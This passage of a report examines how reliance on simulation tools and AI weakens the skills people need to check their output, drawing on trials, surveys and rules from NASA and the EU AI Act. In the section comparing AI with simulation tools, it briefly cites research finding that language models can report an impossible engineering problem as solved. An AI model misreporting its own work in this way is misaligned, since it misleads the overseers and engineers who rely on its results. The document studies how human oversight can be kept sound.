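Experience does not reliably protect people either. The pilots in Casner's study had flown for thousands of hours, and in the larger pilot study, recent practice mattered more than experience. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues also cite research suggesting that even highly experienced auditors can lose expertise if they rely heavily on software for their decisions. The experienced Norwegian doctors are the main exception, but they may have kept their skills because they relied on the AI less.

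### How quickly a skill fades

The clearest figure comes from the 1971 experiment on pilots, in which four months without flying weakened their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of a flight, but not their basic handling of the aircraft. Aviation rules reflect this difference. According to Casner and colleagues, pilots who have not flown for almost two years may still fly alone in conditions where they can see the way, but they may fly on instruments only if the gap is six months or less.

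It is harder to say when in the seven years the accountants lost their skills, and nobody would have noticed the loss if the managers had kept the program. The accountants recovered slowly, by working backwards from old client files to find out how the program had calculated its figures, studying the tax law and attending compulsory training. Their skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, about two years after the managers dropped the program. Nobody compared their recovery time with the time a newcomer would need to learn the same skills, so it is unclear how much their old knowledge helped.

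Checking a simulation is more like navigating a plane than steering it, because the engineer has to work out which forces should balance, choose a simple case for comparison and decide whether a difference matters. If engineers are like pilots, these skills need regular use however well they were learned. But an engineer, unlike a pilot in the air, has time to look up a forgotten formula. Forgetting that the maximum bending moment in a simple beam under uniform load is wL²/8 does little harm as long as the engineer still thinks to compare the simulation's result with such a beam.

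Engineers designed the replacement for Sleipner A by hand, which shows that a profession can keep this skill for about twenty years. But Norwegian engineers had never entirely stopped doing hand calculations.

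## Does AI assistance weaken the people who must check its work?

The pilots in Casner's study had learned to navigate before they relied on a flight computer. Many programmers, doctors and engineers now learn parts of their jobs with AI systems that can write code, answer medical questions or build a simulation model from a written description. Most of these systems are large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text or code to generate more of it. In short trials, people who had an AI do the work for them tended to do worse afterwards without it, while those who asked it for explanations often did as well as people who'd had no AI, or better. Other experiments show that professionals miss many wrong AI outputs, but they don't show that using AI has made professionals worse at noticing them.

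### Fewer errors to learn from

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 people who programmed in Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio. A randomly selected half could use an AI assistant that would write the complete, correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on concepts, reading code, and debugging (finding out why code fails).

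The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The reported 17% loss is therefore a gap in percentage points, and the AI group's score was about a quarter lower than the other group's. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

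The debugging questions come closest to testing whether someone can catch a faulty output, and they produced the largest gap between the groups. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so the result is promising but not firm. They plausibly explain the gap by the errors people met while working. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the median programmer with AI ran into one. Some of these errors taught people how Trio works. For instance, if a programmer leaves out the word "await", an operation never runs, and someone who has tracked down the resulting warning once will know what to look for next time. Diane Griffin, the protein scientist, had similarly learned to check her converted data by writing programs that failed.

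Nobody in the trial knew Trio beforehand, so the AI group failed to acquire a skill rather than losing one they already had. The trial also lasted about an hour, and none of the programmers needed the library for their jobs. The quiz's debugging questions measured whether people could find an error when prompted to look for one. A programmer reviewing an AI's code at work has to suspect an error first, and the quiz did not measure whether participants would have done so.

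### Worse at fractions, better at gene editing

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, and some of these people had an AI assistant that already had the solutions. They could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who'd had the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

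The true gap is probably smaller. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could pass this test by copying answers, so more weaker participants stayed in that group. In the second experiment, the researchers used a short test without AI to decide whom to exclude. The gap shrank to six percentage points, with 71% for the AI group and 77% for the other group, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In the third experiment, which tested reading comprehension, people who'd had the AI answered 76% of the final questions correctly, compared with 89% for those who hadn't.

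The control group had just practised on a dozen problems by themselves, which may explain part of the difference. The rest looks like reduced effort, since people don't forget fractions in a quarter of an hour, pay did not depend on right answers, and anyone could skip a problem. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder. An overseer used to instant answers might likewise skip a ten-minute hand calculation. But the experiments didn't test this directly, because the AI had the correct solutions and nobody needed to check them.

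Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, however, found that students with access to AI while learning did better on a test taken without it. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Half the students could use ChatGPT or another AI, and about 70% of those did. On a test immediately afterwards, students with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group's 56.3%, a gain of 0.28 standard deviations. A week later the gain was 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

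The immediate result is also weaker evidence because students with AI access broke the rules of that test more often. Excluding everyone who admitted doing so cuts the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules a week later, so the smaller gain measured then is more trustworthy.

### Why the trials disagree

All three teams found that results varied with how people used the AI. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers' screens. Programmers who had the AI write their code, or repeatedly asked it to fix their mistakes, averaged between 24% and 39% on the quiz. Those who asked about concepts, or asked the AI to explain the code it had written, averaged between 65% and 86%. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group.

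Contractor and Reyes saw the difference most clearly in the essays. Students who had the AI do the writing handed in essays 1.5 standard deviations better than the control group's, but a week later, writing without it, they did slightly worse than the control group. Students who used the AI to explain things kept most of their lead on the test.

But each of Shen and Tamkin's six patterns of use covers only two to seven programmers, and only about half a dozen of the Middlebury students had the AI do the whole task. The participants also chose how to use the AI, and a curious programmer may both ask for explanations and learn more with or without AI. In Liu and colleagues' data, people who had the AI available but ignored it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the control group. They were probably more able or more motivated from the start, since ignoring the AI is unlikely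 to have improved their arithmetic.

Experiments that randomly assign the type of help avoid this problem. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews one by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school students. An ordinary chatbot raised marks on practice problems by 48% but lowered marks on a later exam without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice marks by 127%, with no detectable loss on the exam. Contractor and Reyes count six experiments that steered people towards better ways of using the same AI, four of which improved later test scores. In the other two, a specially designed tutor did no better than ChatGPT, and written advice on good use did not raise exam marks. Even these experiments control only what the tool offers, as Fan points out, and a student can still click through hints without thinking.

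The trials also gave people different reasons to learn.

| Trial | Instructions and pay | Later score, AI group against control |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Finish as fast as possible, for a flat fee | 50% against 67% |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | No reward for right answers | 71% against 77% |
| Contractor and Reyes, immediate test | Fixed study time, with lottery tickets for right answers | 7.2 points above a control score of 56.3% |

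At Middlebury, students gained nothing by finishing early, and those with AI spent a larger share of their time reading and searching and a smaller share writing. Shen and Tamkin's programmers were told to hurry. A junior engineer with a deadline is more like the programmers, and may spend the time an AI saves on the next job instead of on understanding this one. The Middlebury students were also tested on recalling facts about gene editing, which is useful to a checker, while the programmers were tested on diagnosing faults in code, which is much closer to the work of checking.

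### Programmers at work

Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, looked for long-term effects of AI use by following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, so he inferred it from a pattern in their practice records: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick retries after an error. Among ordinary users, those who showed this pattern more strongly after ChatGPT's release improved more slowly. An increase of one standard deviation in the pattern was associated with gaining about 18 fewer rating points, roughly 6% of the average gain.

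Yao found no clear link of this kind among users who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Among finalists in the main university contest who had started competing after AI assistants appeared, a larger shift towards the pattern was even associated with higher team scores. Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds select people who use AI to practise more effectively and exclude those who use it to avoid practising. That is plausible, but careful programmers who test their code before submitting it would show the same pattern. The shift in practice also did not clearly coincide with the release of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, or ChatGPT. The study is therefore only weak evidence about AI's effect on skill.

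A three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues, which Yao describes, is more useful because it randomised working patent lawyers' access to an AI drafting tool. Senior lawyers who had used the tool later outperformed the control group on a task without it. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them scored either well or badly. The senior lawyers' existing knowledge may have helped them learn from the AI's drafts, much as a senior engineer can learn from a simulation that a beginner would accept.

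Software engineers report both benefits and worries. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 119 practitioners. Most described AI as a routine and productive part of their work. Some turned to it before reading documentation or asking a colleague, though they said they still verified its output. In another survey, *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64% of respondents named declining skills as a problem, but 96% reported at least some learning benefit.

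Neither survey tested anyone's ability, and people are poor judges of how AI affects their own. The Middlebury students who'd had no AI guessed that it would have raised their scores in the second session by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the measured effect. People's claims that they verify AI output may be unreliable too, since some of Hanson's structural engineers admitted they had not checked their own designs.

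In 12 of the 13 accounts from interviews in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), software developers now asked the AI how to write code instead of asking senior colleagues. They still asked seniors about project conventions, business rules and the overall design. When two junior structural engineers asked a senior about drifting snow, the senior discovered that they were stuck on an equation and had missed the principle behind it. An AI might have explained the principle well, but the senior would not have learned what they had misunderstood.

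### How often do professionals catch a wrong answer?

Few experiments measure this directly. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology answered a total of 736 questions, first alone. For each question, they then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

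In 48 cases, the physician started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one. The physicians gave up the right answer in 17 of these cases (35%). They did so in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported the AI's answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where they thought none did. Their own answer was evidence against the AI's, so giving it up is close to automation bias. But the study did not randomly assign good and bad sources, and an unsure physician may have read a source more generously. The study also made physicians commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, a safeguard they might not have at work.

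*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports far more reassuring figures, but they are percentages of all observations, including the many in which the AI was presumably right. In a randomised trial, pathologists examined lung samples with and without AI. They became less accurate after seeing its output in only 0.6% of observations, and 0.2% met a strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. Measured across all their decisions, the dermatology physicians went from right to wrong in just 3%, although they abandoned a right answer in 35% of the cases where the AI contradicted it with a wrong one. If an AI is rarely wrong, a checker who accepts everything will also do little harm on average. The low figures show that the pathologists' use of the AI was fairly safe in this trial, but they are little evidence of how well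 the pathologists caught its errors.

*EduPanel* (2026) measured error detection directly by planting errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asking experts how far they agreed with each rating. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of errors of two points on the rating scale and 55% of errors of four points, the largest planted. Judging a lesson is more subjective than adding up support forces, so engineers might do better where there is a definite right answer.

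Explanations do not reliably help people resist bad AI advice. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Adding a visual explanation did not remove the effect.

An AI's comments can also steer a checker's attention. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study of expert developers who received AI-written reviews of the code they were inspecting. They found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. The designers of Sleipner A similarly used their software's results to decide which parts of the platform to check by hand.

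These experiments measure how much people trust an AI at one point in time. None tested the same professionals before and after months or years of relying on AI, so a dermatologist who accepted a wrong answer might have done the same on the first day of using it. The colonoscopy studies did follow doctors over time, but their results conflict on whether performance without AI declined.

### How far the comparison with simulation tools goes

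A finite element program normally gives the same answer each time it runs the same model. Repeatability like this let the experts in Panama reproduce the treatment-time error and find its cause. Language models can give different answers to the same question. *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (2025) found that Llama 3.3, an older model, was unreliable when it solved simple structural problems repeatedly. It did much better when it wrote code for the calculation and a computer ran the code. An engineer can save and rerun that code, so this approach restores some repeatability. A repeatable answer may still be wrong, as the Sleipner A shear force was.

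Simulation tools also have a tested range. The engineers who used Crater on the Columbia foam knew that the test pieces had been 400 times smaller. An AI system that answers questions about tax, medicine and steel connections has no comparable range, and it may fail at something easy after succeeding at something hard. People may not give such failures extra weight. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people draw diagrams with an AI that was set up to make errors. People used the AI less after seeing more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce their use significantly more than errors on hard ones. An engineer whose program got a simple beam wrong would have good reason to distrust its analysis of a whole building. With an AI, success or failure on one easy task is a poorer guide to the rest of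 its work.

An engineer can check that the forces balance in a structural calculation just as well when an AI did it. Computer code has no equivalent physical law to check against, though people can run it and test it for the situations they think of. A diagnosis or a summary of a long contract is even harder to check, because the checker may have to repeat much of the work.

Language models also present their mistakes differently from simulation tools. If an engineer forgets to support a structure, a finite element program usually stops or reports absurdly large movements, because its equations have no sensible solution. The title of one 2026 paper describes a worse failure: *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved*. Polished plots could already make a faulty simulation look finished, but a language model can also give reasons and references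 for its wrong answer. The dermatology study suggests that this apparent support is what persuades experts to abandon a correct answer.

Checking becomes harder still with AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents produce plans, actions and intermediate results faster than anyone can review them. Users have to approve one request after another and eventually stop reading them, which the paper calls "approval fatigue". The paper also argues that overseeing an AI wears down the skills needed to oversee it. This applies Bainbridge's 1983 argument to agents. It is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and the evidence it cites is stronger for lapses of attention than for a lasting loss of skill.

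Unlike simulation tools, AI systems can look for errors in other people's work. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but together they found 93. Different models miss different errors, so a second model provides a partly independent check. Litvak did not count false alarms, but *To Err Is Human* (2025) did for an AI checker of published AI research. People examined 316 mistakes the checker had reported and confirmed 83% of them. In a separate test, the checker found 60% of 90 planted errors.

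All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were omissions, which he had made by deleting something from the paper. Some of the worst simulation errors were omissions too. The Hartford model left out the smaller bars that were supposed to brace the roof, and the car maker's engineer left out a plastic flap. To notice that something is missing, a reviewer has to know what should be there.

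### Structural engineers with both kinds of tool

AI systems can now build the simulation models themselves. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*, Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues (2026) gave 34 language models written descriptions of mechanical systems, from a swinging row of steel balls to flexible machine parts, and compared the resulting simulations with an expert's. On tasks with rigid parts, the best model succeeded 91.4% of the time and the best downloadable model 86.0%. Tasks with flexible parts were considerably harder. These rates will probably improve, since leading models had already solved almost all of the team's earlier, easier tasks. But a simulation can run without an error message and still be wrong. Such failures are the hardest to notice, and they will matter more if engineers check less as the models improve.

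Suppose an engineer asks an AI to model the 8 m beam from the start of the report, and it enters a load of 2 kN per metre instead of 20. The program will report 8 kN at each support, which is correct for that load, but an engineer who has the drawings can see that it should be 80. If the AI instead enters a blockwork wall as concrete, as the designers of the cracked house slab did, the forces will still balance and this check won't reveal the error. Those designers at least chose to model the wall that way, whereas an engineer using an AI may not know that it made a choice.

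*Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) describes one way to organise the checks. Its developers separate errors in the connection to the analysis program, misreadings of the loads or dimensions by the language model, and breaches of the building code. To check the analysis program, they run ten standard cases after every change. Simple beams must match the textbook formula to within 1%, and frames and trusses must match a separate model in Ansys, another analysis program, to within 2–3%. These are good independent checks of the calculation, but they can't show whether the AI has entered the right load for a new building, so the developers treat misreading as a separate problem.

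An engineer who receives a finished model from an AI is in much the same position as the senior bankers who reviewed results without understanding the algorithms. The engineer also loses the chance to correct faults while building the model, just as the car maker's engineers did when model building moved to Bangalore. Unlike the senior bankers, the engineer can ask the AI to list every assumption it made, but the list may leave out an important one.

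David Prevatt, a professor of civil engineering at the University of Florida, wrote about preserving engineering judgment in a July 2026 article in STRUCTURE magazine. He argues that AI, like codes and earlier software before it, divides engineering into separate tasks that a firm can hand to different people or machines. Senior engineers he spoke to regard AI as another tool, like the slide rule or finite element software, as long as it does not displace independent judgment. Prevatt fears that a firm's drawings and calculations may remain adequate for years while its engineers understand less and less, because few of them follow a building from the first sketch to its performance in a storm.

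This is one engineer's opinion, and he gives no measurements. He also wrote the article with the help of a language model, a tension he acknowledges. But Fan similarly concludes from the trials that the data companies collect on AI use show what people produce with it, not what they can do alone. In the same way, a structural firm that counted only finished drawings would not learn whether its juniors could still recognise a missing load until a model left one out.

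## How can organisations keep their checkers competent?

A firm that finds its juniors can no longer recognise a missing load has to decide how much to spend on restoring that skill. The answer depends partly on how often the firm's tools are wrong. The number of errors that get past the checkers is:

Escaped errors = outputs × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

A more accurate tool can reduce the number of errors that reach finished designs even if checkers become much worse at catching them. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 results and 2% of them are wrong. Checkers who catch 80% of those 20 errors let 4 through. The firm then buys a tool with an error rate of 0.2%, and the checkers, who now have fewer errors to practise on, catch only 40% of them. The new tool makes 2 errors in 1,000 results, and an average of 1.2 get through.

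### When does lost skill matter?

| Tool and checkers | Outputs | Error rate | Detection rate | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tool, practised checkers | 1,000 | 2% | 80% | 4 |
| Better tool, checkers out of practice | 1,000 | 0.2% | 40% | 1.2 |
| Better tool, nobody checking | 1,000 | 0.2% | 0% | 2 |
| Better tool, practised checkers | 1,000 | 0.2% | 80% | 0.4 |
| Better tool, checkers out of practice, more work | 10,000 | 0.2% | 40% | 12 |

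In this example, the better tool would be safer than the old one even if nobody checked it. Practised checkers would still have cut the number of errors that get through from 1.2 to 0.4. Whether that reduction justifies the expense of keeping checkers in practice depends on how much harm an error does.

The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. The firm is worse off if each error that escapes from the better tool does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as one from the old tool. This could happen if the better tool prevents simple slips, such as mixed-up units, but not unsuitable models. The detection rate may also fall for this reason alone, because the remaining errors would be the hardest to notice.

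One error can also affect many projects at once. If a program's database contains the wrong properties for a steel section, every building that uses the section may have the same fault. The average number of errors could be low while the worst case is much more serious than before. A tool that makes analysis easier may also lead engineers to do more of it. At ten times the volume, 12 errors go undetected, three times as many as with the old tool.

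Checkers may also have to manage without their usual tools. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that checks its work with people and an automated checker. The organisation knows that unused skill fades, and it pays for the amount of practice and training that minimises its total costs, including the harm from missed errors.

| Simulated result | Weakest automated checker | Strongest automated checker |
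|---|---|---|
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors detected ten periods later | 77.8% | 71.5% |
| Errors missed over a long history | 15.0% | 8.8% |

With the strongest checker, the organisation stops routine practice. It still misses fewer errors over the long run, but it is almost unable to catch errors when the checker first fails. These results come from a simulation, so they show how the problem could arise but don't measure any real organisation.

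The model also shows why managers who minimise average costs may not keep enough skill in reserve. If the organisation with the strongest checker had to catch at least half of all errors whenever the checker failed, its costs would rise by about 15%. Managers who want this protection have to budget for it, because it will not pay for itself on average. They also need to know when the checker has failed. Staff notice quickly when a program stops running, but they may not notice when a new kind of structure falls outside the range in which the program works well.

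### Estimates and independent checks

The easiest measure is to write down an estimate before running the tool. For the 8 m beam at the start of the report, an engineer would write "80 kN at each support" and then run the program. If it gives 42 kN, the engineer has to explain the difference. An engineer who sees 42 kN first may find reasons to accept it. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that people who oversee AI agents record their own view before seeing the agent's. The firm can also compare the written estimates with the results later.

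Writing an estimate also makes engineers stop to think, as slow calculation once did. According to *Technology and digital*, a guidance page from Britain's Institution of Structural Engineers, calculation used to take up most of the design time, and designers used that time to reconsider their model. Computers have removed the delay, so the institution now thinks engineers need more formal ways of developing and assessing models.

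The evidence for estimating first is indirect. Hanson's students estimated first in a course that improved their judgment, but the course changed several other things too. The physicians in the dermatology study all gave their own answers first, yet they abandoned about a third of their correct ones when the AI contradicted them with a wrong answer. Estimates are also too rough to catch small errors. An estimate accurate to within 20% would reveal a shear force at half its true value but not a support force that is 10% too low. Mitchell and colleagues add that users may dislike systems that make them work before seeing the answer.

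An independent check by a different method can be more precise, but it takes longer and covers fewer results. The engineer also has to choose what to check without relying on the tool's own list of critical places, which left out the tricell wall on Sleipner A. Picking places at random would probably have missed that wall too, because there were several thousand places to choose from. Checking one example of each kind of wall would have included a tricell wall and needed far fewer calculations.

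A firm also has to check the tools it uses for checking, because a second method may share a mistake with the first. Gan and Gan give the example of a human reviewer and a second AI model that both rely on the same incorrect reference material. Many engineers do their "hand" checks in spreadsheets, and IStructE warns that people often write a spreadsheet for one job and later reuse it informally, which can introduce errors.

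### NASA's rules for simulations

NASA has gone further than most organisations in writing down what people should know about a simulation before they rely on it. After the Columbia accident, it set up the Diaz Team to apply the investigators' lessons across the agency. Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues, in *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*, describe NASA's simulation standard as one of the resulting measures. Another reason for the standard, according to NASA's chief engineer, was that the agency relied more and more on simulation, including where tests of whole systems were "difficult at best" (quoted in Zang, 2010).

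The current version, NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), contains 43 requirements. Many require teams to record details such as a model's assumptions, units, known defects and limits. Teams also record a finished model's permissible uses, based partly on the range in which it has passed verification and validation. Anyone who wants to use the model compares the new job with that record. Such a record for Crater, the program that estimated the damage to Columbia, would have shown that the foam was far outside the tested range.

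The engineers already knew that, but the warning was much weaker by the time it reached the managers. NASA's handbook on applying the standard (NASA, 2026) therefore lists caveats that should accompany the results, including broken assumptions, use outside the model's limits, error messages during the run and any requirements the team did not meet. The report to managers should also cover the uncertainty in the results and the qualifications of the people who produced them.

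These rules help with two of the four reasons faulty outputs pass. They give checkers information they might otherwise lack, and they make it harder to overlook a known problem. They do less to maintain skill. The standard recommends, but does not require, that NASA teams decide what training their people need, including training in how to recognise unrealistic results. It also doesn't require technical reviews, only a record of the results if a review takes place.

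The standard is compulsory only where a NASA directive or contract cites it, though the agency highly recommends it for critical decisions. Teams can get approval to adapt the requirements to their project. This flexibility makes sense because NASA models things as different as sloshing fuel and Mars landings, but a hurried team could use it to avoid the more demanding requirements.

Keeping the records also takes time. Neither document reports whether NASA's engineers have caught more errors since the standard took effect. The handbook cites studies in which surgical teams had fewer deaths and complications after adopting checklists. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because a surgical checklist mostly reminds people of steps they already know how to do, whereas an engineer may tick "results look realistic" without being able to judge whether they are.

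### Regular work without the tool

Skills that need regular use fade unless people do some of the work themselves. The best-known policy for preventing this is in aviation, and Gan and Gan summarise it. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), citing an increase in handling errors, encouraged airlines to include manual flying in ordinary flights and in training. Three years later, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots kept up their manual flying. The FAA was also poorly placed to find out how often pilots flew manually.

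The World Economic Forum's opinion article *The oversight paradox* uses pilots as a model for office workers, saying that pilots "must regularly fly without autopilot", although the 2013 FAA notice only encouraged this. The article is still right that employers should be responsible for practice, because an employee with a deadline will usually choose the faster method.

Other rules set a minimum amount of recent practice. An American airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter, and anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Operators also take a test every year and practise responding to abnormal events, sometimes on a simulator.

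Such minimums are easy to enforce, but they may not maintain the right skill. The pilots in Casner's study had most trouble with navigating and with investigating a faulty instrument, and three landings would give them little practice at either. A structural firm that required one hand calculation a month could have the same problem, because its engineers might size the same simple beam every time and never practise deciding what to check.

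Engineers can practise checking outside live projects. Gan and Gan cite a medical review by McGaghie and colleagues, which found that simulated exercises with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. An engineering firm could base its exercises on finished projects, since it already has the drawings and knows the answers. One day a month would take about 5% of an engineer's working time. The main uncertainty is whether such exercises cover the variety of problems engineers meet in real work.

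If a firm waited until it needed the skill before retraining people, errors would start to escape before the training took effect. In Gan and Gan's example, people lose 10% of their capability in each period, and new training takes four periods to help. A team that starts with exactly the capability it needs, 1.00, falls to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.73 before the training helps. To have enough in the fourth period, it must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.37, or 37% more than the minimum. The rates are invented, but the accountants who lost their fixed-assets program did take about two years to recover their skills.

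### What seeded errors can prove

An organisation can measure its checkers' detection rate by seeding errors in the models they review. A manager might change a load in one model and a support in another, and keep a sealed list of the changes. After the review, the manager counts how many the checkers found and corrects the rest before anyone uses the designs. Software testers have long planted faults in programs, and the reactor operators' simulated emergencies work in a similar way.

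A small test gives only a rough estimate of the share of errors a checker catches. Suppose a checker finds 14 of 20 seeded errors, or 70%. If we treat the errors as equally hard and independent, the 95% confidence interval for the checker's true detection rate runs from about 46% to 88%. A checker who normally catches half of such errors would find 14 or more about 6% of the time, and one who normally catches 85% would find 14 or fewer about 7% of the time.

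In the first example, with 20 errors in every 1,000 results, the checker would miss about 2 errors at a detection rate of 88% and about 11 at 46%, so the firm can't tell from this test whether its checking is good or poor. If the checker found 140 of 200 seeded errors, the interval would narrow to about 63–76%. To have a good chance of noticing a fall in the detection rate from 80% to 70%, the firm would need roughly 300 seeded errors in each of two tests. Few firms could plant that many for one person, but they could combine results across a department to estimate its overall detection rate.

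The test also has to include correct work, because a checker who rejects everything will find every error. Gan and Gan combine the two rates in a standard measure called d′ ("d-prime"), which is calculated as

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct results rejected)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.645. A checker who catches 70% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of correct results scores about 2.2. Another who catches 80% of errors but rejects 30% of correct results scores about 1.4, because they are worse at telling correct results from incorrect ones.

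This measure can help separate lost skill from automation bias. In Gan and Gan's model, if the person and the automated checker provide independent evidence, the square of their combined score is the sum of the squares of their separate scores. For example, people who catch half of the errors and reject 5% of correct results score 1.645 alone, and a checker might score 2.5. Together they should reach √(1.645² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.0 and catch about 91% of errors. If people score well alone but much less than 3.0 with the checker, they still have the skill. They may be deferring to the checker, or both may miss the same errors. People who score badly alone lack the skill.

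Seeded errors are also limited to those someone has thought of, which checkers may find easier to catch than unexpected ones. Checkers who know about the programme may look harder. This is good for the designs, but if the firm later stops planting errors, the measured rate will overstate how many errors checkers catch. Each planted error also puts the design at risk until somebody removes it.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that checkers who miss a planted error should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. They warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse it to judge performance. Checkers would then have a reason to concentrate on planted errors instead of real ones.

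### Whole problems, authority and time

Most of these measures assume that people have already learned to judge a result. Juniors can learn this by taking a problem from the first sketch to the final result and defending their choices to a senior. The bankers in Anthony's study who worked this way understood their tools better than the others. The main drawback is that it takes up seniors' time, and it fails if the seniors don't understand the tool either.

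AI makes it tempting to give juniors only the final step, checking its work. The World Economic Forum article describes a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts, and asks when the lawyer would stop noticing an important omission. A junior in that position might never have learned to notice such omissions. A firm could let juniors use AI for most projects but have them build some models themselves. Gan and Gan suggest recording which production and checking tasks people still do, because job titles don't reveal this.

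Checkers also need enough time. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to check where the AI was likely to be wrong or where a grade was borderline. This is sensible if they know the AI's weaknesses, but it could repeat the mistake at Sleipner A if they rely on the AI itself to flag what to check.

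Hiring more reviewers may not solve the problem if the people who make the final decisions are still overloaded. Gan and Gan give the example of ICLR, a large AI research conference. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions rose by about 60% and the number of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide what to accept, grew by only 32%, so the average load per chair rose from 11.6 papers to 14.1. A firm that adds junior checkers without freeing up its senior engineers would face the same problem.

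Authority matters most when a checker has doubts but no proof. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that overseers must understand when to intervene and have the power to do so. Otherwise they are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means, like the engineers who wanted photographs of Columbia. Mitchell and colleagues propose that nobody should check a result they would benefit from approving, and that employers should drop productivity targets that discourage careful checking.

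Organisations could catch more errors by giving checkers more freedom to reject results. In Gan and Gan's model, when the strongest automated checker fails, people who reject 5% of correct work catch 21.5% of the errors. If they may reject 20% of correct work, they catch 50.6% with no additional skill. The extra rejections cause delays and repeated work, so managers have to accept in advance that many rejected results will turn out to be right.

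### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act will make some of this a legal duty. European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, covers "high-risk" AI systems. The companies that provide them must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for unexpected results
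- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene or stop the system safely

When a system identifies someone from a distance by their face or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

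These rules address most of the reasons why a faulty output passes, but they barely cover how checkers stay competent. Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't explain how overseers should keep their skills when AI does the routine work, or how an organisation should test whether they could manage without it. An employer might satisfy the wording with a training course while its staff slowly lose the skill. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the awareness rule will be hard to enforce, and argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address the design and working conditions that cause automation bias. People can also know about a bias and still fail to resist it. The physicians who had trained on AI's weaknesses still followed its wrong advice.

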